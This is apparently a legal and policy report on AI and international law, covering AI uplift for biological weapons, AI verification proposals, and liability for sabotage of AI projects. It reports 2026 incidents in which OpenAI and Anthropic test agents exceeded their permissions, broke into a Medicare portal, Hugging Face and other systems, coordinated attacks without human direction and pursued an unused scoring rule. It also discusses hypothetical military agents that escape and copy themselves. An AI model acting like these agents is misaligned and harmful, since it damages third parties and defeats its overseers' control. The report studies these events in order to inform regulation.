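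Article X is a further objection to reading Article III's ban on assistance broadly. It commits states to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information for peaceful biology, which many poorer countries see as their main benefit from the treaty. If any useful tool counted as assistance, so would a textbook or a university course. Article III therefore works best against deliberate help to a known weapons programme.

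### Governments' duties over companies

Article IV is a better basis for regulating AI companies because it makes governments responsible for prevention. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that a similar duty in the Genocide Convention requires states to use all means reasonably available to them to prevent genocide, but does not require them to succeed. The court limited its ruling to genocide. If the same approach applies to Article IV, a government would not be at fault merely because a company's model helped an attacker, but it might be if the company had warned that the model gave serious help and the government had done nothing. In that case, the company's published findings could be used as evidence against the government.

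Neither Article IV nor Resolution 1540 specifies what a government must require of an AI company. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its accompanying code of practice lists biological weapons among those risks. American federal law makes it a crime to knowingly help a foreign state or an organisation obtain a biological weapon, but this would rarely apply to a company that released a product to the public.

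The United States has also loosened its preventive rules. President Trump cancelled a 2023 order on AI that included biological safeguards. His officials questioned a 2024 policy that required sellers of genetic material to screen their customers, according to the Russian technology site iXBT, which drew partly on the Washington Post. Trump ordered a replacement for the policy by August 2025, but it had not appeared a year later. Screening can stop an attacker who has a plan but still needs physical materials, whichever AI model produced the plan. Pacific Forum, a think tank in Honolulu, adds that open models are largely free of enforceable commitments against harmful use.

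### Whether the ban reaches software

A state that develops a biological weapon breaches Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention whether or not it uses a chatbot to do so. It is less clear whether the software itself can be illegal. The article covers agents, toxins, and equipment "designed to use" them for hostile purposes, and a general-purpose model is none of these. A lawyer could argue that a government that built software solely to design such weapons had already begun to develop them. An opponent could reply that the text lists physical things. The argument for a breach seems stronger, because the ban on development would mean little if it applied only once laboratory work began.

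The purpose test works less well for a general-purpose AI model with millions of users than for a secret military laboratory. Investigators can sometimes infer what the laboratory is for, but the model has no single purpose, and the same answer may help a student or an attacker.

States could also use export controls, since Resolution 1540 covers technology on their national control lists. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing research on bird flu. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside two years later without settling the main issue. Most export rules exempt information that is already public, so they are poorly suited to open models, which anyone can download. An American rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the most capable closed models, but not open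 ones. The Trump administration scrapped it that May.

AI might make export controls easier to run. SIPRI (2026) reports that companies and universities are considering it for classifying products and screening buyers.

Some analysts want a new agreement between governments. *Trump-Xi Summit*, published in September 2026 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, urged Trump and Xi to start work on AI and biological weapons at once if the companies' reports were correct. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement as "disconnected from reality". The history of the 2001 protocol supports his doubts about a binding deal with inspections. It is a weaker argument against smaller steps, such as sharing test results or screening orders for genetic material, which governments can take without inspecting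 each other.

### Trump's plan to verify the ban with AI

On 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". This was a surprise, because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades. Fluegel notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant". But the White House published no plan, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a commentary in The Trench by a specialist who has attended the Convention's meetings for 29 years.

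States in the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to report each year on their laboratories and disease outbreaks. AI could help them complete the forms, translate them and find inconsistencies. It could also search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of a hidden weapons programme. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI could usefully help states compare and interpret information, but cannot create a verification system that they have not agreed to.

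AI also could not establish what a laboratory intends. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of the world's 50,000 laboratories are secretly working on weapons. A program that flags 90% of these laboratories and only 1% of the others would produce about 500 false alarms and 4 or 5 correct ones. Somebody would then have to visit the flagged laboratories, and the Convention has no inspectors. The program might also miss a government that hid its work from public records. States would also have to trust the software, and the INSS article warns that hostile users could alter it to conceal violations.

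American officials gave more detail at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among its questions. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested using AI to improve states' reports, flag worrying research, detect outbreaks early and screen orders for genetic material. These tasks are useful, but most concern prevention and public health. According to The Trench, he mentioned verification again only at the end, without connecting it to AI, and the United States submitted no working paper.

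### The working group in 2026

The official talks have continued with little reference to Trump's plan. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the Convention, and verification is one of its seven topics. Its chair is Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who also pressed for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The group decides by consensus. By December 2025 it had formally agreed on about half of its draft report, according to CBW Events. Russia then blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting.

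By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that this included nearly all the passages on what future verification talks might cover. The percentage overstates the progress, since delegates can abandon every agreed paragraph if they do not adopt the whole report. Even if adopted, the text would only create another group to discuss verification. American delegates questioned any reference to "legally-binding" measures, which suggests that Trump's speech had not changed their position on the main issue. The daily accounts of the session record no discussion of his AI system.

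Other parts of the draft could do more about AI. One would create a permanent body of scientists to advise the parties on new technology and report every year. The treaty has never had such a body, and AI can change a lot in the five years between review conferences. NTI has proposed a similar science review, a stronger secretariat, and regular assessments of how well each country implements the ban.

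The group's final session is due on 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. A few delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum would work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which could support investigations after an attack but does not ban developing biological weapons.

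## AI agents that broke into outside computer systems in 2026

A company's AI model can also cause harm abroad accidentally. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the computers of an Australian government agency and several companies. The damage was small, but the intrusions raised the question of what duties a state has when a company on its territory loses control of a program. An intrusion into a power grid or missile-warning network would be much more dangerous, since officials might mistake the accident for an attack.

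### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had assigned it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. It reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. The agent then retrieved some non-public data from the Medicare site, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

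OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. The company told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, by emailing a public inbox for security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI said it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and ordered a review. He also wanted to know why the government's systems had missed the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

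On 10 November the government accepted the review's 18 recommendations but did not publish its findings. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says ministers plan to require AI companies to report such incidents and to set up a regulator that can impose significant penalties. They expect to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone.

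### Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches

In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed the agents. They were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, although most already had the answer they needed.

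The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data. According to the company, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in July did not understand how serious it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that the agents also entered the systems of companies other than Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive,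 Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) adds that two of the three organisations had not noticed the breaches. Most of what is known about these breaches comes from the companies responsible, and organisations that did not notice a breach cannot check the company's account of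 it.

OpenAI has since said that its agents affected dozens of third parties, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*

### Whether the Medicare breach was an act of the United States

OpenAI is an American company, so Australia might try to hold the United States responsible. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, Australia would first have to show that the intrusion was attributable to the United States. Four of the articles could apply.

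- Article 4 covers state organs, and OpenAI is a private company. A court could treat it as an organ in all but name only if it depended completely on the government, which selling software to federal agencies does not show.
- Article 5 covers private bodies to which the law gives some governmental power, such as a company that runs a prison. It applies only while they are using that power. A company testing its own product on questions about health spending is not governing anyone.
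- Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by Nicaraguan rebels it had armed and financed, because it had not controlled the operations in which they committed them. There is no public evidence that American officials even knew about OpenAI's test.
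- Article 11 covers private conduct that a state later adopts as its own. In 1979 Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran, and Iran's leaders then endorsed the occupation and kept it going. The Court held that this made it an act of the state. The United States has not endorsed the Medicare intrusion.

On the known facts, the intrusion was not an act of the United States. The agent's independence makes little difference because it is a program that OpenAI ran, so the legal question is about the company's links to the government.

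### What the United States owed Australia

The United States could still have failed in its own duty of due diligence. In the leading case on that duty, *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice said that every state has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, killing more than 40 sailors. The court held Albania responsible for giving no warning, though it did not find that Albania had laid the mines. It concluded that Albania must have known about them because Albania kept a close watch on the strait.

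An Australian claim would probably fail because of the word "knowingly". OpenAI itself did not notice the intrusion for weeks, and the judges said in 1949 that controlling a territory does not by itself prove knowledge of what happens there. Australia could argue instead that American officials should have regulated dangerous tests. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on a shared river, the same court said due diligence includes vigilance in enforcing rules on private operators. But in June 2026 nobody had publicly reported an AI agent breaking out of a test and into a foreign government's computers. The United States would find it harder to claim surprise at an intrusion after July.

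Another obstacle is that the harm was small. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of the law on cyber operations by an international group of scholars, limits a state's duty of due diligence to operations with serious adverse consequences. Reading statistics and file names falls well short of that threshold.

States also disagree about whether the duty applies online as a matter of law. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands say it does. The United States has not accepted this, and Israel has expressed doubts. Britain points out that a group of UN experts listed a similar commitment among its voluntary norms in 2015, which suggests that states did not yet regard it as binding. Under Australia's 2017 cyber strategy, a state was expected only to take reasonable steps if it knew of a wrongful act and could stop it.

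A duty that depends on knowledge gives governments a reason to avoid finding out what their companies are doing. The *Tallinn Manual* reduces this problem by extending the duty to what a state should have known. A reporting law like the one Australia plans would also help, because a government that receives reports cannot claim ignorance.

### Whether the intrusion breached Australian sovereignty

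Sovereignty gives a state authority over its territory, including the computers there. Governments hold three main views on when a foreign state's cyber operation breaches sovereignty.

The African Union, which has 55 members, declared in 2024 that unauthorised access by a state is unlawful even if it does no damage. France had said in 2019 that entry into its systems could be enough to break the law. Germany and Canada do not count an operation as a breach of sovereignty if its effects are negligible. Britain denies that there is a separate rule on sovereignty in cyberspace. It relies on the ban on intervention, which applies only when one state coerces another in matters that are for the other to decide, such as how to run an election. The Pentagon's top lawyer, Paul Ney, moved some way towards the British view in 2020, when he said that state practice did not support a general ban on unauthorised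 cyber operations abroad.

All three views concern what states do to each other. OpenAI's conduct was not attributable to the United States, so the United States did not breach Australian sovereignty under any of them. Australia can still treat the intrusion as a crime under its own law.

If the US military had been running the same agent, with the same instructions to research health spending, the intrusion would have been an act of the United States even if the agent went beyond its orders, because the armed forces are a state organ. Lack of intent would not be a general defence either. Under the articles, whether a breach requires a particular state of mind depends on the obligation, and the sovereignty rule, as usually stated, requires none. Similarly, a military aircraft that crosses a border through a navigation error has still entered foreign airspace without permission.

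The United States might plead force majeure, which under Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible or unforeseen event makes it impossible to comply. But a state cannot use this excuse if it accepted the risk of such an event, and switching off an agent's usual safeguards looks a lot like accepting that risk.

| Who ran the agent (invented, except the first) | Act of the United States? | If entry is enough | If effects must be more than negligible | If only coercion counts |
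|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for its own test | No | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| A contractor, on the military's instructions | Yes, unless the intrusion fell clearly outside the job | Breach if it is a US act | Probably no breach | No breach |
| The military | Yes | Breach | Probably no breach | No breach |
| The military, and Medicare payments stop for a week | Yes | Breach | Breach | No breach unless the aim was to coerce |

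In any case where the United States breached international law, it might owe Australia an apology and the cost of repairing the portal, and Australia could take countermeasures. Australia could not claim self-defence in any of the four cases, because none comes close to an armed attack.

### When an accident looks like an attack

Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during the July intrusion and used AI to analyse them, but *The five-day gap* reports that the company still could not tell which model was attacking. Delangue suspected a leading AI laboratory. Schneier says that if the model had belonged to a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis.

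Officials have been wrong before about who was behind an intrusion. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, hackers entered hundreds of military computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. Investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young man in Israel. The error did no lasting harm, partly because the investigators had several weeks to correct it.

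An AI agent could make such a mistake more dangerous. It might enter many networks within hours, and an intruder looking for test answers may leave much the same traces as one preparing sabotage. If one of those networks carried missile warnings during a crisis, its owner might fear that an enemy was trying to disable the warnings before a strike. Leaders could then raise their nuclear alert level, which would alarm the other side. This sequence requires several bad decisions in a row, and the 2026 cases are evidence only for the first step, an unintended intrusion that the victim cannot explain.

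The law already requires a government to be sure before it uses force. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the International Court of Justice rejected an American claim of self-defence against Iran because the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible for a missile attack on a tanker. The judges also considered whether a mine had been meant for American ships, which suggests that an accident may not count as an armed attack. But courts decide such questions years later, so in a crisis a quick admission from the company that ran the agent would help more. The United States and China could pass one on through their new incident channel if the company had told its own government. OpenAI's 83-day delay over Medicare would have made the channel useless.

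### Military agents that spread beyond their targets

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that the greater danger comes from agents that governments build for attack, meaning fully autonomous programs that plan and carry out cyber operations.

They argue that military agents would probably target an enemy's electricity, fuel and water services, because threatening them is a powerful form of pressure. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an attack destroys its government. Fear of falling behind would push states to deploy such agents before testing them properly. An agent could then escape during an operation or from the laboratory.

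An escaped agent would be harder to stop than a runaway drone because a drone soon needs fuel and ammunition, while software can copy itself. If copies spread across many countries and some survived each clean-up, the agent could keep returning to attack infrastructure. Dubber and Lazar think removing every copy might require rebuilding parts of the world's telecommunications. They admit that coordinating a large model across scattered computers would be slow and difficult, but expect well-funded states to manage it within a few years.

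When the paper was written, the weakest part of its argument was the assumption that an AI system could direct a whole operation by itself. The paper acknowledged that no reliable system could yet do so. The Hugging Face attack makes the assumption much more plausible, since it lasted for days without human direction and combined the work of hundreds of agents. But the attack also supports the objection that such systems are fragile. OpenAI found that agents got in each other's way and that many kept attacking to satisfy a scoring rule that its test did not use.

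The July attack is weaker evidence for the claim about survival, because the agents were part of OpenAI's evaluation runs, which the company could stop. An escaped military agent would have to find enough powerful computers elsewhere and keep their owners from noticing. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes of data without detection, but running a large model undetected for months is harder than copying files once.

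They also assume that governments would take the risk. States have reason to keep control of cyber weapons that could damage their own economies. The designers of Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, gave it a date after which it would stop spreading. But states that want control may still fail to keep it. Stuxnet infected computers far outside Iran, and NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released against Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world and hit Russian companies too.

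The largest gap is between disruption and mass death. Dubber and Lazar cite more than $14 billion in damage from two 2017 programs, NotPetya and WannaCry, but neither is known to have killed people on anything like a catastrophic scale. WannaCry disrupted British hospitals, but a researcher triggered its built-in off switch within hours. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015, engineers restored it the same day by operating switches by hand. Maas and colleagues used a threshold of a million deaths for catastrophe. To reach it, an agent would probably have to keep power or water off across several countries for weeks. Dubber and Lazar's looser definition starts at about the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami.

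The Ukrainian example supports their best advice, which is to keep manual controls and paper backups and to divide networks so that one breach cannot spread everywhere. These measures also help against ordinary criminals.

Dubber and Lazar doubt that an international ban would work, because cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state that reveals one for inspection makes it useless. Under existing law, however, a self-copying agent aimed at any power station it could find should fail a weapons review, because its users could not limit its effects to military targets. A state that released such an agent would also remain responsible for the release, even after losing control of the agent.

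### Adding small incidents together

A state that suffers many minor intrusions may want to invoke the accumulation of events doctrine, under which linked incidents can together amount to an armed attack even if none would alone. The International Court of Justice has discussed the idea several times, including in *Oil Platforms*, where it found that the incidents were too minor "even taken cumulatively". It has never relied on the doctrine to find that a state could lawfully use force.

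Lawyers who accept the doctrine usually look for a common attacker and a connection between the incidents. *Aggregating Illegality*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, argues that the law must adapt to AI-enabled ransomware, which criminals use to lock files until the victim pays. Adding incidents together makes sense for these campaigns because a gang could otherwise do enormous damage through many small attacks.

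Accidental intrusions fit the doctrine badly. The incidents involving OpenAI's agents affected dozens of organisations and had a common source, but nobody had planned a campaign, no state was behind them, and the total harm was far less than that of an armed attack.

The doctrine could also make accidents more dangerous. If one laboratory's faulty agents entered 50 of a rival country's networks in a month, that country's officials would see what looked like a coordinated operation from a single country. Letting them add the intrusions together would bring them closer to claiming self-defence when they most needed to investigate. Adding up incidents is safer when calculating compensation or deciding whether a government ignored repeated warnings, because a mistake there would not start a war.

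### Why computer-crime law struggles with AI agents

National criminal law applies directly to companies, so prosecutors do not have to attribute the act to a state. But it usually requires intent. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, explains that an agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company had intent or knowledge, which is very difficult if the agent did something its operator neither ordered nor foresaw.

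Australian police did not investigate the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The article's claim that the agent broke no current law goes further than the evidence, since no court or police force examined the question.

American law raises the same difficulty. According to Mondaq, a company that switches off safeguards but leaves an agent connected to outside networks might fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's provision on reckless damage. But that provision also requires the defendant to have accessed the computer intentionally, so recklessness about the damage is not enough. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks a criminal case would be unlikely to succeed, according to Khaleej Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack,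 who is legally responsible?* (2026).

Victims may do better by suing for negligence, which means showing that the company failed to take reasonable care. Calo expects this to become easier, because companies can no longer say that nobody could have foreseen such an incident. Some lawyers would make companies pay even when they were careful, much as Crootof proposed for autonomous weapons. Hugging Face could have tested these arguments, but Delangue said at the end of July that it would not take legal action for now.

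Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the Australian review told officials to explore a different kind of offence, for companies whose models engage in harmful conduct and that fail to take "reasonable steps" to prevent it. Prosecutors would argue about the company's precautions instead of its intentions. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubts that fines would deter such wealthy companies and wants the people who run them to face criminal liability. Prosecutors would then have to show what each executive knew or should have known. That may be hard when, as at OpenAI, one team sees the warning signs but the managers who could act on them do not.

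## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

A government might attack a foreign AI developer to stop a rival state from pulling too far ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that major powers would sabotage any rival that came close to controlling superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. They called this stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time.

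### How the threat is meant to work

The argument assumes that the first country with superintelligence could dominate all the others. For example, its AI might design missile defences good enough to cancel out their nuclear weapons. Other governments could not rely on that country's promises. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that the system was only for peaceful purposes. Other governments would therefore sabotage the project before the system was finished. If the leading country expected this, it might hold back or agree to limits.

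Sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would find out what the rival was building, and hackers or insiders might then secretly corrupt its training data. If that failed, the saboteur could launch open cyberattacks on data centres. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds physical strikes on the computers and the energy infrastructure that supplies them. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the last step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. MIRI is a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence altogether.

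The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Both ideas depend on each side staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to fortify their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar choice in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences.

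MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence mainly in timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM would strike before its rival had attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. They see MAIM as a way to gain some years for states to set up inspections and a more stable arrangement.

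### A simple model of the decision

A simplified model, with invented numbers, shows what a government would have to estimate before it attacked. Sabotage pays if

s·p·L > C + r·R

Here, s is the chance that the sabotage works, p is the chance that the rival would otherwise gain a decisive advantage, and L is the loss that would follow. C is the direct cost of the operation, r is the chance of retaliation, and R is the harm retaliation would do.

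Suppose that s = 0.5, L = 1,000, C = 10, r = 0.3 and R = 200. If p is 0.2, the expected benefit of sabotage is 100 and the expected cost is 70, so sabotage is worthwhile. If p is 0.1, the expected benefit falls to 50, which is less than the cost. The break-even value of p is 70 ÷ 500, or 0.14. If an intelligence agency estimated p at between 0.05 and 0.3, its leaders still wouldn't know whether to attack, because that range includes values on both sides of the break-even point.

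| Invented case | Sabotage pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 14% |
| Sabotage works one time in four | 28% |
| Retaliation is three times as likely | 38% |
| The feared loss is twice as large | 7% |
| Retaliation would do ten times the harm | Never |

Leaders who accept the most alarming descriptions of superintelligence would attack on weak evidence, because a larger L lowers the break-even point. The last row shows how a rival could deter the saboteur. If retaliation might mean nuclear war, sabotage could be a bad choice even for a government certain of losing the race.

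Another assumption of the model is that successful sabotage removes the danger permanently. If sabotage only delays the project and leaves half the danger in place, the break-even point doubles to 28%. A government with time to spare could also wait for better intelligence.

### Spying and hidden sabotage

Legal scholars have written very little about MAIM, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did not discuss its legality when they set out the strategy. The closest legal analysis is an earlier book chapter, published in 2024, in which the American lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen asked whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development by corrupting its data. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* summarises the chapter.

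International law contains no general ban on peacetime espionage, although almost every country punishes foreign spies under its own criminal law. Corn and Jensen argue that no rule makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself either. They therefore think a carefully designed operation could slow China's progress without breaking international law. Governments that share Britain's view of sovereignty could agree. The African Union holds that a state breaks international law as soon as it enters another state's systems without permission, so even cyber espionage would often be illegal.

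The rule against intervention is a greater obstacle, because it forbids a state from using coercion in another state's own affairs. Corn and Jensen say that whether corrupting data is legal depends mainly on the intended outcome. If the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive China of a protected choice, the operation might count as coercion. They add that states have left little or no record of how they apply this test to cyber operations.

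For example, a saboteur might secretly alter training data so that a Chinese model performs badly and its developers blame themselves. Nobody has demanded anything of the Chinese government, so a lawyer could deny that it was coerced. The sabotage is much harder to defend if the saboteur warns China that the damage will continue until it closes the project. But a threat deters only a government that knows about it, so the sabotage that is easiest to defend in law would deter the least.

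Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state could fear sabotage without knowing who was responsible for it. That is true, but they also want saboteurs to show their growing discomfort through escalating attacks, which sounds a lot like coercion. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an early critique for RAND, that such threats would be "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the real coercion comes from the state seeking total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. To claim self-defence in law, they would have to show an armed attack or at least an imminent one.

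### When sabotage becomes a use of force

The UN Charter does not define "force", and Pobjie's *Prohibited Force* says the term's meaning in Article 2(4) had not been clearly defined before she proposed her own framework. To decide whether a cyber operation counts as force, many governments compare its scale and effects with those of a conventional attack. By that test, slowing a training run would probably not be force, but using malware to disable a data center's cooling and ruin thousands of chips probably would be.

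The best comparison to sabotaging an AI project is Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until some of them broke, while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Many lawyers regard it as a use of force, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so. The United States and Israel, which most experts believe were responsible, have never officially admitted it, so neither has had to justify the attack. Stuxnet is therefore a poor precedent for arguing that such attacks are lawful.

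Even if destroying chips is a use of force, it may not be an armed attack, a term the International Court of Justice reserves for the gravest uses of force. In that case, the victim could take the saboteur to court or the Security Council but could not lawfully use force against it. The United States has long rejected this distinction and holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. If another government destroyed American chips, the United States would therefore probably claim a right to respond with force.

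A missile or drone strike on a data centre is plainly a use of force. Such strikes have now happened, though for reasons unrelated to stopping superintelligence. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes how Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel started a war with Iran by attacking it. A nearby strike damaged a third centre in Bahrain. According to The Intercept (2026), Iranian state television said that Iran wanted to highlight the centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. It was unclear whether the centres had such a role, or whether the strikes had hindered anyone's armed forces.

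Because a war was already under way, the main legal question was whether the buildings were military objectives under humanitarian law. A peacetime attack to stop an AI project would raise the same question, but the attacker would first need a legal justification for using force at all. The Iranian strikes also show that an American company's computers may be in a country that is not part of the AI race. Bombing them would be a use of force against that country too.

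Article 2(4) of the UN Charter also prohibits threats of force. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that a threat is illegal if carrying it out would be illegal. Governments can defend nuclear deterrence as a threat to respond to an attack, and the Charter allows such a response in principle. A government that announced it would bomb any data centre training superintelligence could not use this defence, and the announcement alone might break the Charter.

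### Self-defence before an attack

Lawyers usually trace the right to act before an attack to the *Caroline* incident of 1837. British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer that was carrying supplies to Canadian rebels. In the correspondence that followed, the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain must show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

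Some lawyers think the UN Charter abolished even this narrow right, because Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs". Others, including Corn and Jensen, accept self-defence against an imminent attack. Few defend preventive war, which targets a still distant or uncertain danger. ARROWS's *Predictive Defense Systems and Pre-Emptive Strikes under International Law*, a law firm's guide, says preventive strikes are generally illegal.

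An AI project would almost always fail the *Caroline* test. Training takes months, and a country that finished a superintelligent system would still have to decide to attack someone with it. Corn and Jensen found it extremely unlikely that China's AI development would count as an imminent armed attack. They were considering AI in general, so an advocate of MAIM could say that theirs was an easier case than the projects MAIM would target. Their conclusion still seems right for most of those projects, since gaining a dangerous ability is different from preparing to use it.

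The case for a looser test is that waiting could make self-defence impossible. If a superintelligent system could disable a country's nuclear weapons within hours, the last chance to resist might come while the system was still in training. Some governments and scholars already ask whether a state is facing its last opportunity to prevent an attack, rather than how soon the attack will begin. But they also require good evidence that an attack is coming, and a rival's AI laboratory might instead be seeking profit, prestige or protection against the state that feels threatened.

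On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor under construction near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel said that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons, and that this was the last chance to bomb it without spreading radioactive material over the city, because it would soon start operating. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors had reported no violation.

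On 19 June the UN Security Council, with the United States voting in favour, unanimously adopted Resolution 487. In it, the Council strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. But the Council imposed no sanctions, and Israel paid no compensation. Britain's delegate said there had been no instant or overwhelming need for self-defence, which suggests he applied the *Caroline* test and found that Israel had failed it. The resolution is therefore stronger evidence that preventive attacks are unlawful than that every use of force before an enemy strikes is unlawful.

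The strike on Osirak closely resembles an attack on an AI data centre. In both cases the target is a civilian facility that might later give a rival a decisive weapon, and the attacker argues that waiting would be too dangerous. The legal case for attacking an AI project may be even weaker, because Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, whereas no treaty forbids superintelligence.

Later strikes are less clear as precedents. When Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in September 2007, few governments protested and the UN Security Council did nothing. But Israel did not admit responsibility until 2018, so other governments had no legal claim to accept or reject. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Israel's defenders could argue that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran. The United States and China could not make that argument in peacetime.

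Hendrycks and Khoja say that states could consider a bid for dominance through superintelligence an "act of war". They expect governments to accept sabotage more readily as the danger becomes clearer. Law can change in this way, but other states would have to accept the new rule. A rule that allowed attacks on any project that might lead to dominance would probably expose American data centres to attack first, so the United States has a strong reason to oppose it.

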